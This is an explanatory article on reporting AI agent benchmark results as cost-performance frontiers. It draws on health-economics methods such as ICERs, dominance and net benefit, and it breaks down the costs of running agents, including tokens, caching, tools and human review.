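# Reporting AI capability evaluations as cost-performance frontiers

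## Why one accuracy number is not enough to compare AI agents

Cost-performance reporting means publishing an AI system's test score together with the money or computation used to get it, usually as a graph of one against the other. The usual alternative is a leaderboard that ranks systems by score alone. Reporting cost matters most for AI agents, because their running costs vary enormously and their scores tend to rise with spending.

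A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps on a task, such as opening a file, changing some code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system ranks higher on its scale if, for instance, it needs little supervision or the model itself decides which step comes next. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and two agents can use the same model and differ only in their scaffolds.

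Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model on a task. Researchers call the computation involved "inference compute" or "test-time compute". A budget is a limit on the tokens, money or time an agent may use on one task. An ordinary chatbot answer hardly needs a budget. Noam Brown (2026), in the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, puts the cost of a ChatGPT query without reasoning at under a cent. The developers of SWE-Agent, an early coding agent, capped each run at $4, enough for hundreds of thousands of tokens according to Kapoor and colleagues.

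Instead of accuracy, some evaluators report a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Like accuracy, a time horizon depends on the budget for each run, so it is not a fixed property of the model. In *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, one recent model's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task.

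### Why more spending raises the score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it then draws one at random. The same agent can therefore succeed at a task on one run and fail on another. Kapoor and colleagues point out that outputs vary even at "temperature zero", the setting that is supposed to remove the randomness.

Retrying a task raises an agent's chance of solving it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a 96% chance in thirty. Retries only help if there is a way to identify the attempt that worked. Programming tasks often come with tests that do this, so a developer can keep sampling until a solution passes. Kapoor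 and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Its accuracy rose from near zero without retries to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million, where a problem counted as solved if any of the system's top ten answers was right.

When no test exists to check the answers, a developer can sample many answers and take the most common one. Brown's example is Minerva, a language model whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with this method. The gains level off before 100 samples. Liu's notes on the same lecture, *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, explain that this happens because the samples tend to share mistakes and the most common answer may be wrong, in which case more samples only confirm it.

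Money can also pay for longer work on a single attempt. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 was an early example, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points to o1's accuracy on AIME, a school mathematics competition. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes a similar pattern for brute-force retries, where the cost of each further point grows roughly exponentially between scores of about 20% and 80%.

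Agents benefit even more from long attempts, because they can explore, notice mistakes and fix them. The time they can usefully work has grown quickly. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's International Mathematical Olympiad model for hours, and scaffolds in 2026 keep models working for days or weeks.

### What a ranking by accuracy hides

In an invented example, agent A solves 80 of a benchmark's 100 tasks at an average of $15 a task, and agent B solves 76 at $2 a task. A league table that lists only accuracy would rank A four percentage points ahead, without showing how much more it costs.

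The whole set costs $1,500 with A and $200 with B, so A's four extra successes cost $1,300, or $325 each. Whether they are worth that depends on what a failure costs. If a person finishes each failed task for $50, the total is $2,500 with A and $1,400 with B. If each failure costs $500, the totals are $11,500 and $12,200, and A is cheaper.

The ranking can also mislead someone who cares only about accuracy. Suppose B always solves 70 of the 100 tasks, never solves 18, and solves the remaining 12 half the time, for an average of 76, and that a test shows whether each attempt worked. If B can retry the tasks it fails, with up to three attempts per task at $2 each, the expected number of solved tasks rises to 80.5 and the average cost to $2.90 a task. B now scores higher than A at less than a fifth of the cost, with no change except the retries. A might also gain from retries, but a single score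 doesn't show whether it would.

### Capability curves and the frontier

The remedy is to test each agent at several budgets. Suppose that no test of correctness is available this time, so that extra money goes into longer work, and that each agent uses its whole budget. The results (invented again) might look like this:

| Budget per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 58% | 76% |
| $5 | 71% | 78% |
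| $15 | 80% | 79% |
| $40 | 86% | 79% |

Each column is a capability curve, meaning one agent's score plotted against its budget. The evaluation organisation METR (2026), in a review of capability metrics, writes the curve as a function s(x), where x is expenditure. Readers can use it to find the score at a given budget or the budget needed for a given score. At $5, A scores 71% and B scores 78%. B needs $2 to reach 75%, while the smallest budget in the table at which A reaches that score is $15. B does not reach 80% at any budget in the table.

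The cost-performance frontier belongs to the whole table. It is the set of systems or settings for which nothing else scores at least as well for no more money. Here it has four members: B at $2, B at $5, A at $15 and A at $40. The other four entries drop out. A at $5, for example, scores 71%, and B gets 76% for $2. A frontier can mix points from several agents in this way, and a new competitor can push an agent off it while that agent's own curve stays exactly where it was. Someone who wants to know what a bigger budget would do for an agent needs its capability curve. Someone choosing which agent to run needs the frontier. (In "frontier model" the word means something else, namely one of the most advanced models available. Such a model can be missing from the cost-performance frontier if something cheaper scores as well.)

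The two curves in the table cross somewhere between $5 and $15. Comparing both agents at the same budget is fair at that budget, but which agent wins depends on the budget the evaluator chooses.

### How the proposal developed

The idea of reporting performance against cost is older than AI agents. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) review four decades of criticism of how researchers test language systems. They credit Dodge and colleagues (2019) with performance-budget curves, though the hidden budget in that work was for developing a system. They trace a complaint that evaluations leave out practical costs to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020).

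The call to account for cost when evaluating agents dates from a blog post of 30 April 2024, *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*. In it, Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan asked whether a 2% gain in accuracy for 100 times the cost is really an improvement, and proposed that evaluators plot accuracy against cost. The paper that followed in July argued that every evaluation of agents should control for cost. One reason was that a leaderboard that ignores cost rewards people for building very expensive agents. Another applies even to researchers who don't care about money. Simply retrying can raise accuracy, so a higher score is evidence of a better design only if the spending was comparable. Kapoor and colleagues supported this by showing that simple retry strategies matched elaborate coding agents at much lower cost.

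Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI who had earlier built poker programs, came to the same graph for a different reason. Kapoor and colleagues feared that heavy spending makes weak designs look strong, while Brown argues that uncontrolled or small budgets hide how good the newest models are. In *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, an interview in The Transcript Desk, he traces the problem to the discovery that models do better when a prompt asks them to reason step by step, and says that reasoning models put it beyond doubt. He made the argument in an April 2026 conference talk, *The Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (Brown, 2026), and at length in an essay that June.

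The release of GPT-5.5 prompted the essay. In the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown said that the model's published scores were only a few points above GPT-5.4's on some benchmarks, and that people doubted at first whether it was much better. But at maximum settings GPT-5.4 thinks for much longer, and Brown says the gap is substantial when thinking time is equal. Unequal compute can also make a model look better than it is. Running a model five times and keeping the best response gives results that look like those of a better model, unless someone checks how much compute was used.

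Brown argues that evaluators can no longer let every model run until its score stops rising and then compare the final scores. He says this worked in 2022, but with a reasonable scaffold the newest models can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks, which is too long to wait. Evaluators can instead compare models at a stated budget of tokens, money or time, or plot performance against compute. Brown has a stake in the matter because the method he criticises understated the abilities of his employer's model, but his argument does not depend on which company's model gains. He also applies the argument to safety testing, where a small budget could hide a dangerous ability.

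Evaluators have partly moved beyond reporting a single score. AISI now tests models at several budgets and asks other evaluators to report capability curves. In September 2026, the home page of Artificial Analysis, an independent comparison site, showed average cost per task alongside its intelligence index, and the site listed the same model at different reasoning settings as separate entries. Still, METR describes a score at one fixed expenditure as the typical way to report most evaluations.

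### When one score is enough

METR makes a respectable case that a single raw score is fine if it barely changes with spending and the agent had a reasonable budget. Brown accepts this for older models, and told No Priors that GPT-3 with $10 million could not do much more than GPT-3 with $10. METR relied on the same logic in its work on time horizons, where it set token limits high enough for success rates to level off.

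On some benchmarks, even recent models gain little from a larger token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a grader marks against doctors' criteria. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising the cap to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark where the usual budget is already as high as 16 million tokens, nearly doubling it added 0.3 percentage points. A full curve would add very little for someone who only wants to know how these models perform on these tests with this scaffold.

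It is hard to know in advance whether a curve is flat. Evaluators have to test more than one budget to find out, and the finding may not carry over to the next model. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, McFadyen and colleagues saw the two oldest models level off early while the later ones generally kept improving. A plateau can also come from the test's own rules, such as a limit on the number of steps. HealthBench scores stayed flat as models used more tokens, but rose when the models could submit several answers and keep the best. AISI is working on a compromise it calls a "minimum informative budget", which evaluators would find by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. A score reported below that budget is only a lower bound.

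Accuracy scores also leave out price, even when more spending no longer raises them. Suppose agent A levels off at 80% for $15 a task and agent B at 76% for $2. One score for each, measured at an ample budget, is enough to show that A is more capable. But a buyer with 100 tasks still has to decide whether four more successes are worth an extra $1,300.

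## How health economists compare treatments on cost and effect, applied to agents

Like people choosing between AI agents, health services must decide whether a treatment that works better than the old one is worth its higher cost. Since the 1970s, health economists have measured the effects of treatments in a common unit and calculated what each additional unit costs. AI evaluators already use some of their ideas. For example, the cost-performance frontier, which many AI papers call a "Pareto frontier" of accuracy against cost, applies a rule known in health economics as dominance. Health economists' other tools, such as willingness to pay and net benefit, still apply to benchmark scores mostly by analogy.

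### A common unit of effect

Asthma drugs and hip operations benefit people in different ways, so a health service that pays for both needs some way to compare them. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. Economists value each state of health on a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death, with negative values for conditions that people consider worse than death. They then multiply that value by the number of years a patient spends in that state. Ten years at 0.8 come to eight QALYs, and a treatment that raised the value to 0.9 for those ten years would add one more.

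The values come from surveys. In the time trade-off method, researchers ask how many years in perfect health would be as good as ten years with a given condition. If the answer is eight, the condition gets a value of 0.8. Patients and the general public often answer differently. IQWiG's *General Methods* (2025), the handbook of the German institute that assesses medical treatments, prefers the patients' answers because patients know the condition. The handbook acknowledges ethical and conceptual objections to the QALY, but describes it as the most widely used method of its kind.

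In *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices* (1977), an early statement of the approach, Weinstein and Stason argued that because health-care resources are limited, the ratio of net cost to net health benefit can be used to set priorities, with life expectancy adjusted for quality of life. They also recommended discounting, giving costs and benefits less weight the further off they are. Discounting matters over a patient's remaining lifetime, but hardly at all for a benchmark run that ends within days.

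For an agent, the nearest equivalent of a QALY is a solved task, with every task counting as one.

### Dominance in a study of eye screening

Some of these analyses have evaluated AI as the treatment. In *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening for diabetic retinopathy in rural China*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared no screening with two programmes that screen for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In both programmes, a medical team photographs patients' retinas. Ophthalmologists grade the photographs in one programme, and AI software grades them in the other.

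The comparison was a simulation, not a trial. The model followed 1,000 hypothetical patients from an average age of 44 for 35 years, and moved them each year between states such as mild retinopathy, sight-threatening retinopathy and blindness. A year without retinopathy had a value of 0.94 and a year of blindness 0.81. Counting only the health system's costs, the results per patient were:

| Option | Cost | QALYs |
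|---|---|---|
| No screening | $0 | 16.59 |
| AI screening | $180.19 | 16.76 |
| Ophthalmologist screening | $215.05 | 16.71 |

AI screening cost $34.86 less than screening by ophthalmologists and gave about 0.04 more QALYs, or roughly two extra weeks of healthy life. The totals in the table are rounded. One option dominates another when it is at least as effective, costs no more, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. AI screening dominated screening by ophthalmologists because it was better on both.

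Health economists often draw such comparisons on a cost-effectiveness plane. They put one option, the comparator, at the centre and plot how another differs from it in effect (usually left to right) and in cost (bottom to top). With the ophthalmologists at the centre, AI screening lies in the lower right, where options are better and cheaper. The decision is easy there, and also in the upper left, where options are worse and more expensive. It is harder in the upper right, where a better result costs more, and in the lower left, where a worse result saves money.

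For the hard cases, economists calculate the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), which is the extra cost of moving to the next better option divided by the extra effect. Compared with no screening, AI screening cost $180.19 more and added about 0.16 QALYs, so its ICER was $1,107.63 per QALY. The $325 per extra success in the earlier two-agent example is also an ICER.

An ICER is useless when one option dominates, meaning it costs less and works better. Switching from ophthalmologists to AI saves $34.86 and gains 0.04 QALYs, which gives a ratio of about −$870 per QALY. A programme that cost $34.86 more and lost 0.04 QALYs would have the same ratio, so Huang and colleagues print "dominated" instead of a number.

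Whether $1,107.63 per QALY is good value depends on willingness to pay, the most a decision-maker would spend for one more unit of effect. Huang and colleagues used a threshold of one to three times China's GDP per head, or $10,255 to $30,765, and the ICER for AI screening was far below it. When they added costs to society, such as travel, lost working time and the consequences of blindness, the ICER rose to $10,347, but AI screening still dominated ophthalmologist screening. They also varied all the model's inputs at once in 10,000 simulated runs, and ophthalmologist screening was never the most cost-effective option at any willingness to pay.

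The AI software was worse at detecting the disease. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, was 90.79%, against 96.00% for the ophthalmologists, so a ranking by sensitivity would have put the ophthalmologists first. Huang and colleagues attribute the software's lower cost to grading, which cost $1.45 a patient with the software and $3.21 with an ophthalmologist. They don't explain the extra QALYs. The software gave fewer false alarms, which may be part of the reason, but the accuracy figures for the two came from separate published studies, and the gain that depends on them is only two weeks over a lifetime. The cost saving is the more reliable result. Benchmark accuracy, like sensitivity, measures a step towards what the user wants, so a ranking by accuracy may not match a ranking by final results.

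### Five agents, worked in full

Suppose an evaluator runs five agents, A to E, on the same benchmark. A costs $1 per task and solves 40% of the tasks, B costs $2 and solves 46%, C costs $4 and solves 70%, D costs $6 and solves 68%, and E costs $12 and solves 78%.

C is cheaper than D and solves more, so it dominates D, and D drops out. The evaluator then lists the remaining agents from cheapest to most expensive and calculates an ICER for each step up. For the first step, the evaluator compares A with running no agent, which costs nothing and solves nothing.

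| Agent | Cost per task | Accuracy | ICER without D | ICER without B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 40% | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| B | $2 | 46% | $16.67 | – |
| C | $4 | 70% | $8.33 | $10 |
| E | $12 | 78% | $100 | $100 |

The fourth column shows that each extra success costs $16.67 when moving from A to B but only $8.33 when moving from B to C, so anyone willing to pay for the step to B should go on to C. Economists call this extended dominance, meaning that a mixture of A and C gives a better result than B for the same money. On 300 tasks, B costs $600, or $2 a task, and solves 138 (46%). Giving 200 of those tasks to A and 100 to C also costs $600 but solves 80 + 70 = 150 (50%).

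With B removed, moving from A to C costs $3 more per task and adds 30 percentage points, or $10 per extra solved task. Moving from C to E costs $8 more per task and adds 8 points, or $100 per extra solved task. A buyer who values a solved task at less than $2.50 should run none of the agents. The best choice is A for values between $2.50 and $10, C between $10 and $100, and E above $100.

The order of the steps matters. An evaluator who forgot to remove D would find that moving from D to E costs $6 for 10 points, or $60 per extra success, and might recommend E to a buyer who values a success at $70. That buyer would do better with C. Comparing E directly with A makes E look even better, at about $29 per extra success, because it averages the large, cheap gain from A to C with the small, expensive gain from C to E.

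Net benefit gives the same answer without any sorting. It is the effect multiplied by willingness to pay, minus the cost. If w is the value of a solved task, e the accuracy and c the cost per task, then

net benefit = w × e − c.

The buyer picks the agent with the highest figure. Here are the results for three values of a solved task:

| Agent | w = $5 | w = $50 | w = $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **$1.00** | $19 | $79 |
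| B | $0.30 | $21 | $90 |
| C | −$0.50 | **$31** | $136 |
| D | −$2.60 | $28 | $130 |
| E | −$8.10 | $27 | **$144** |

An agent with accuracy e₂ and cost c₂ has a higher net benefit than a cheaper, less accurate one with accuracy e₁ and cost c₁ whenever w is greater than (c₂ − c₁) / (e₂ − e₁). That fraction is the ICER, so the best choice switches at exactly $10 and $100. Being on the frontier only means that an agent could be the right choice for someone. B and D are never the best choice, but at w = $50, D has a higher net benefit than E, which is on the frontier.

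Stinnett and Mullahy's *Net Health Benefits* (1998) introduced this approach to health economics as an alternative to the ratio. Their version divides the cost by willingness to pay and subtracts the result from the effect, which gives net benefit in units of health. Multiplying through by willingness to pay gives the money version used here. Their main concern was that confidence intervals for a ratio are unsuitable in many situations. Net benefit also distinguishes two cases that the ICER can confuse, because at any willingness to pay it is higher for a better and cheaper option and lower for a worse and more expensive one.

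Net benefit requires a value for w, which might come from the cost of a failure or from what a person would charge for the same work. An evaluator who doesn't know the buyer's value for w can publish the switching points instead.

### The stepped frontier and the straight-line hull

The cost-performance frontier in this example consists of A, B, C and E. B belongs to it because no other single agent does at least as well for $2 or less. On a graph, this frontier is a staircase that stays flat at each agent's score until the budget reaches the next agent's cost. Joining A, C and E with straight lines instead gives the upper edge of the convex hull. Every point on those lines represents a mixture of the two agents at the ends of its line.

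| Average spending per task | Best single agent | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 46% (B) | 50% (A and C) |
| $3 | 46% (B) | 60% (A and C) |
| $4 | 70% (C) | 70% (C alone) |
| $8 | 70% (C) | 74% (C and E) |
| $12 | 78% (E) | 78% (E alone) |

Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan drew the convex hull in their 2024 comparison of coding agents. They explain in the *Appendix for the article AI leaderboards are no longer useful* that a user can pick one of two agents on the frontier with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and so reach any point on the line between them on average.

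Mixing agents works for a buyer with many tasks who cares about the total bill and the total number solved, but it doesn't suit every buyer. If no single task may cost more than $2, the buyer can't use C, and B is the best agent available. Mixing also doesn't help someone with only one task, who will pay either $1 or $4, not the average. The buyer must also be able to run both agents, and maintaining a second scaffold or contract costs money. On the 300 tasks above, the mixture solved 12 more than B. If setting up a second agent costs $600, those extra successes cost $50 each.

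In medicine, mixing also raises a fairness problem, because some patients get the worse treatment to save money. Dividing software bugs between agents doesn't raise this problem, but dividing customers' requests may. A company that sends a third of its customers' requests to C and the rest to A gives some customers worse service at random.

A buyer who has a value for each success and no fixed budget gains nothing from mixing, because the net benefit of a mixture is the average of its parts and can't be higher than that of the better part. B is never the best choice for this buyer, even if mixing is impossible. A has a higher net benefit than B when a success is worth less than $16.67, and C has a higher net benefit than B when it is worth more than $8.33, so at least one of them beats B at every value. B is the right choice only when the budget is limited and mixing is ruled out.

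A random mixture is also a crude way to combine agents. If a test shows whether an answer is right, the buyer can try A first and send only the failures to C. That costs $1 plus 60% of $4, or $3.40 a task, provided C costs no more on the tasks A fails. Even if C solves everything that A solves, the combination still reaches 70%, for less than C alone. But the test has to be reliable. Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan tried a similar strategy, moving up a chain of four models whenever a program failed the example tests that came with the problem. The chain was slightly less accurate than GPT-4, its most expensive model, because some of the cheaper models' programs passed the example tests but failed the final evaluation.

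Many AI charts use a logarithmic cost axis, on which $1 and $2 are as far apart as $2 and $4. A straight line between two points on this axis gives the wrong values for mixtures. The line between A and C would pass through 55% at $2, but the mixture gives 50%. To show the hull correctly, the evaluator has to calculate the mixtures first and draw the resulting curves.

Both versions are worth publishing if they are labelled. The staircase contains only agents that someone has tested. The hull shows what a buyer with many tasks could get from the same agents.

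### Why accuracy divided by cost misleads

A simpler summary would be accuracy per dollar. A gets 40 percentage points per dollar, B 23, C 17.5, D about 11 and E 6.5, so A comes first. The trouble with this measure is that it ranks A first whether a solved task is worth $5 or $5,000. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a program that guesses at random scores about 25% at almost no cost, so it has a better ratio than any real agent.

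The ratio is the right measure only when there is an endless supply of equally valuable tasks, failures do no harm and money is the only limit. In that case, $1,000 spent on A solves 400 tasks, and the same money spent on C solves 175. Searching a huge body of code for bugs might meet these conditions. Weinstein and Stason's use of a ratio to set priorities makes sense for a similar reason, since a health service can fund the programmes with the best ratios first and continue until the money runs out. Those programmes don't exclude one another, but a buyer with 100 particular tasks has to choose one agent or mixture for each, and so needs to know what one more success costs.

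One AI paper, *MedCoG* (Zhao, Guan and colleagues, 2026), bases its measure directly on the ICER. It describes an agent that answers medical questions and decides how much help to use for each one, such as step-by-step reasoning, similar past cases or a database of medical facts. The paper compares this agent with other methods built on the same model, GPT-4o. Its measure, Inference Incremental Efficiency (IIE), divides a method's gain in accuracy over ordinary step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought) by its extra cost. IIE is therefore the inverse of an ICER, with the same baseline for every method.

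The table gives some of their results on hard medical questions. The last column comes from dividing each method's change in accuracy by its IIE.

| Method | Accuracy | IIE | Extra cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 28.0% | baseline | – |
| Self-Refine | 31.2% | 0.345 | $9 |
| MultiPersona | 32.8% | 0.162 | $30 |
| AFlow | 34.5% | 0.141 | $46 |
| MedCoG | 37.5% | 0.438 | $22 |
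| MedPrompt | 23.8% | −0.208 | $20 |
| MDAgents | 20.3% | −0.165 | $47 |

Leave MedCoG aside for a moment and compare Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, with AFlow, which searches for a good sequence of steps. Self-Refine's IIE is more than twice as high. But AFlow answers 33 more questions correctly per 1,000 for about $37 more, which is roughly $1.10 per extra correct answer. Anyone who values a correct answer to a hard medical question at more than that should prefer AFlow. IIE can't show this because it compares both methods with chain-of-thought and never with each other. (MultiPersona falls to extended dominance here, since the step up to it from Self-Refine costs more per correct answer than the step from it to AFlow.)

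IIE is even less reliable when it is negative. MedPrompt is more accurate than MDAgents and adds less than half as much cost, so it dominates. Yet its IIE is lower, at −0.208 against −0.165. Dividing a loss in accuracy by a larger added cost brings the result closer to zero, so a method less accurate than the baseline can improve its score by costing more.

Zhao and colleagues chose chain-of-thought as the baseline because all the methods build on it, and IIE does show whether a method is worth adding to chain-of-thought. Their main result also holds under a proper comparison. MedCoG dominates AFlow, and it gets 63 more correct answers per 1,000 than Self-Refine, with each additional correct answer costing about 20 cents.

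They offer a second measure, inference density, which doesn't need a fixed baseline. They fit a curve to the best existing methods, with accuracy equal to α ln(cost) + β, and use it to estimate what those methods would have to spend to match a new one. Dividing that estimate by the new method's actual cost gives its density, which is 6.2 for MedCoG. The fit is very close, but MedCoG's 37.5% accuracy is higher than any of the existing methods reached, so the 6.2 depends on the curve holding beyond the data. The measure would be more reliable for a method whose accuracy falls within the range of the data.

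### What a solved task is worth

A health service can compare the ICER of eye screening with that of a hip operation because a QALY is supposed to be worth the same in both. NICE, which assesses medicines for England's National Health Service, relies on this when it applies one standard range, now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, to most medicines. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 until 1 April 2026, according to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, an analysis from the consultancy Maple Health Group.

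Solved benchmark tasks have no such common value. Repairing a fault in a large program and answering a medical exam question each count as one success on their own benchmarks, but nobody would pay the same for both. If an extra success costs $100 on a coding benchmark and $1.10 on a medical one, the medical agent isn't necessarily the better buy.

The ICER also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Suppose its designers add 100 easy tasks to the original 100, C and E always solve the new tasks, and each agent's cost per task stays the same. C now scores 85% and E 89%. E still solves eight more tasks than C, but the buyer pays the extra $8 on 200 tasks instead of 100, so the ICER doubles from $100 to $200.

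The QALY gives health economists a common scale for comparing treatments, which benchmarks lack, but NICE doesn't apply the same limit on cost per QALY to every treatment. It accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of ultra-rare diseases, and it allows higher prices for some other treatments, such as those that can cure.

A German method that avoided the QALY is a closer model for AI. German law required IQWiG to advise on the highest price that public insurers should pay for a drug, but not to set priorities between diseases. IQWiG's *General Methods for the Assessment of the Relation of Benefits to Costs* (2009) therefore compares treatments within one therapeutic area at a time. The analyst plots every relevant treatment with cost on the horizontal axis and benefit on the vertical axis, like an accuracy-cost chart, and joins those not ruled out by ordinary or extended dominance.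 IQWiG calls the resulting line the efficiency frontier. It corresponds to the straight-line hull, so B would not be on it. *The efficiency frontier approach to economic evaluation of health-care interventions* (Caro and colleagues, 2010) summarises the expert panel's proposals behind the method. A treatment on the frontier or to its left is reasonably efficient, and one to the right needs further justification at its price.

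For a drug more effective than any on the chart, analysts extended the last segment of the frontier. Gandjour, in *Reimbursement prices of new, innovative medicines in Germany* (2025), states the rule that the new drug's ICER relative to the next most effective drug should not exceed that drug's ICER relative to the one before it. For the five agents, the last segment runs from C to E at $100 per success. A new agent that solved 80% of the tasks would score two points higher than E, so the rule would accept a price of up to $14 a task.

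The rule is attractive because it relies on existing market prices, so nobody has to put a value on a solved task. Its weakness is that if E is overpriced, the next agent can be overpriced in proportion. A buyer who values a success at $30 should stay with C rather than choose either of them.

Economists objected that the method works on one disease at a time. In *The IQWiG methodology paper version 1.0*, a critique that Germany's association of research-based drug makers hosts on its website, Drummond and Rutten argued that it was unwise not to check whether decisions were consistent across therapeutic areas. They also thought this might be unfair to patients, who could get new treatments sooner for one disease than for another. The fairness objection has little force for benchmarks, but the consistency objection applies to a company that pays for both coding agents and customer-service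 agents from one budget. Separate frontiers can rule out bad choices in each area, but the company has to decide how much it values a fixed bug and a satisfied customer before it can divide the money.

Germany has since abandoned the method. Since 2011, drug makers and insurers had been able to request such an evaluation if price negotiations failed, but neither side ever had. IQWiG (2023) thought the complexity of the procedure was probably one reason. Its revised methods no longer require a comparison of every treatment for a condition or produce a recommended price. The main result is now an ordinary ICER against a chosen comparator. This is a weak argument against frontiers for agents, because evidence on drugs usually comes from separate trials with different patients, whereas an evaluator can run every agent on the same tasks.

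Two of IQWiG's original conditions need attention when applied to AI. First, benefit had to be measured on a scale with roughly equal steps, so that a gain from 40 to 50 meant as much as one from 70 to 80. A count of solved tasks meets that condition if the tasks are equally valuable. A rating based on which of two answers people prefer may not, and dollars per rating point would then be hard to interpret. Second, IQWiG declined to evaluate new treatments that were worse than existing ones, even if they were much cheaper. Evaluators of agents shouldn't copy that rule, because a buyer may gladly give up two points of accuracy to pay a tenth of the price.

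Agents, unlike drugs, can also change while keeping the same name. *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by NICE, describes an AI assistant built into patient records whose behaviour changes with remote updates, so sound evidence about it may no longer apply. The report recommends that NICE tie its guidance to a particular version, configuration and use, and decide in advance which changes should trigger a review. For agents, that means recording the model version, scaffold, settings, date and prices behind every point on a frontier. A price change alone can alter the frontier. For example, if D's developer halved its price to $3 a task, D would join the frontier, and C would become the best choice only once a buyer valued a success at more than $50, up from $10.

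## What counts as the cost of running an agent

The comparisons so far took each agent's cost per task as given. To calculate it, an evaluator has to decide which expenses to include and which prices to apply, and either decision can change which agent looks cheaper.

### Tokens and the cache

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at every step the scaffold resends the whole history, including the instructions, the tool descriptions and everything the agent has read and written. Providers reduce this expense with prompt caching, which stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them on the next call. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), the repeated part costs roughly a tenth of the normal price, but only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the stored one. A scaffold that edits the history loses the discount on everything after the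 edit.

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, write the cost of one call as

C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O

where R is the number of tokens read from the cache, W the new input written to the cache, U the new input that the scaffold doesn't store, and O the output. Each p is the price of one token of that type. Output includes any hidden reasoning. The token bill for a run is the sum over all its calls.

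Coding records from a Taiwanese electronics company show how much caching affects cost. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) tracked one developer's use of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 over 28 days. The last column shows what the same tokens would have cost without caching.

| Type of token | Millions | Price per million | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
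|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 1.0 | $5.00 | $5 | $5 |
| Cache writes | 108.1 | $6.25 | $675 | $540 |
| Cache reads | 15,202.0 | $0.50 | $7,601 | $76,010 |
| Output | 20.2 | $25.00 | $504 | $504 |
| **Total** | **15,331.2** | | **$8,785** | **$77,059** |

Charging the full price for all input would overstate the bill almost ninefold. Ignoring cache reads because they are so cheap would give a total of $1,184, which misses 87% of the actual cost. The average request carried about 480,000 tokens of input, so rereading the history alone cost about 24 cents per request.

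The choice can also change a ranking, because some agents use the cache much more than others. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) reports costs both at list price and with cache discounts. Among the agents that used the cache, 36% to 92% of input came from it, depending on the model. If two models at those extremes had the same input cost at list price, a 90% discount on cached input would make one almost four times as expensive as the other for input.

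### Tools, experiments and failed runs

A tool call adds to the token bill even if it returns almost nothing, because it usually adds a step in which the model rereads the history. At the prices Park and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5, a single file search by an agent with 100,000 tokens of history costs about 2 cents in cache reads, and fifty cost $1.10. When Park and colleagues compared runs with histories of similar length, the ones with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much. Some tools, such as commercial search services, also charge their own fee.

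An agent's cost also depends on its scaffold. On 100 programming and command-line tasks, Park and colleagues found that two commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, easily cost twice as much as bare-bones ones with the same model, mainly because their instructions and tool descriptions were longer. Accuracy hardly changed. A cost measured with one scaffold therefore may not hold for the same model in another.

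Agents that do research or train models also need computers for their experiments. In *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026), each agent had up to ten hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to build a cheap way of processing millions of items. The paper's cost formula counts only tokens, and GPU use has a separate time limit. At an assumed $2 an hour, ten hours of GPU time would cost $20. The average reported cost for GLM 5.3 Flash, one of the cheaper models, was $0.81 a run, so the omitted GPU cost could be much larger than the reported token cost for that model.

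The cost of running an agent also includes failed runs, which tend to be expensive. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software tasks, four times each. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Averaging only the successful runs would understate both models' costs, especially Kimi-K2's.

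### Human checking

The remaining item is the time people spend reviewing and repairing an agent's work. Gui (2026), in *From Efficiency to Sufficiency*, a paper on automated essay scoring, adds it to the money paid out:

direct cost = money paid + Σ (hours × hourly cost of staff)

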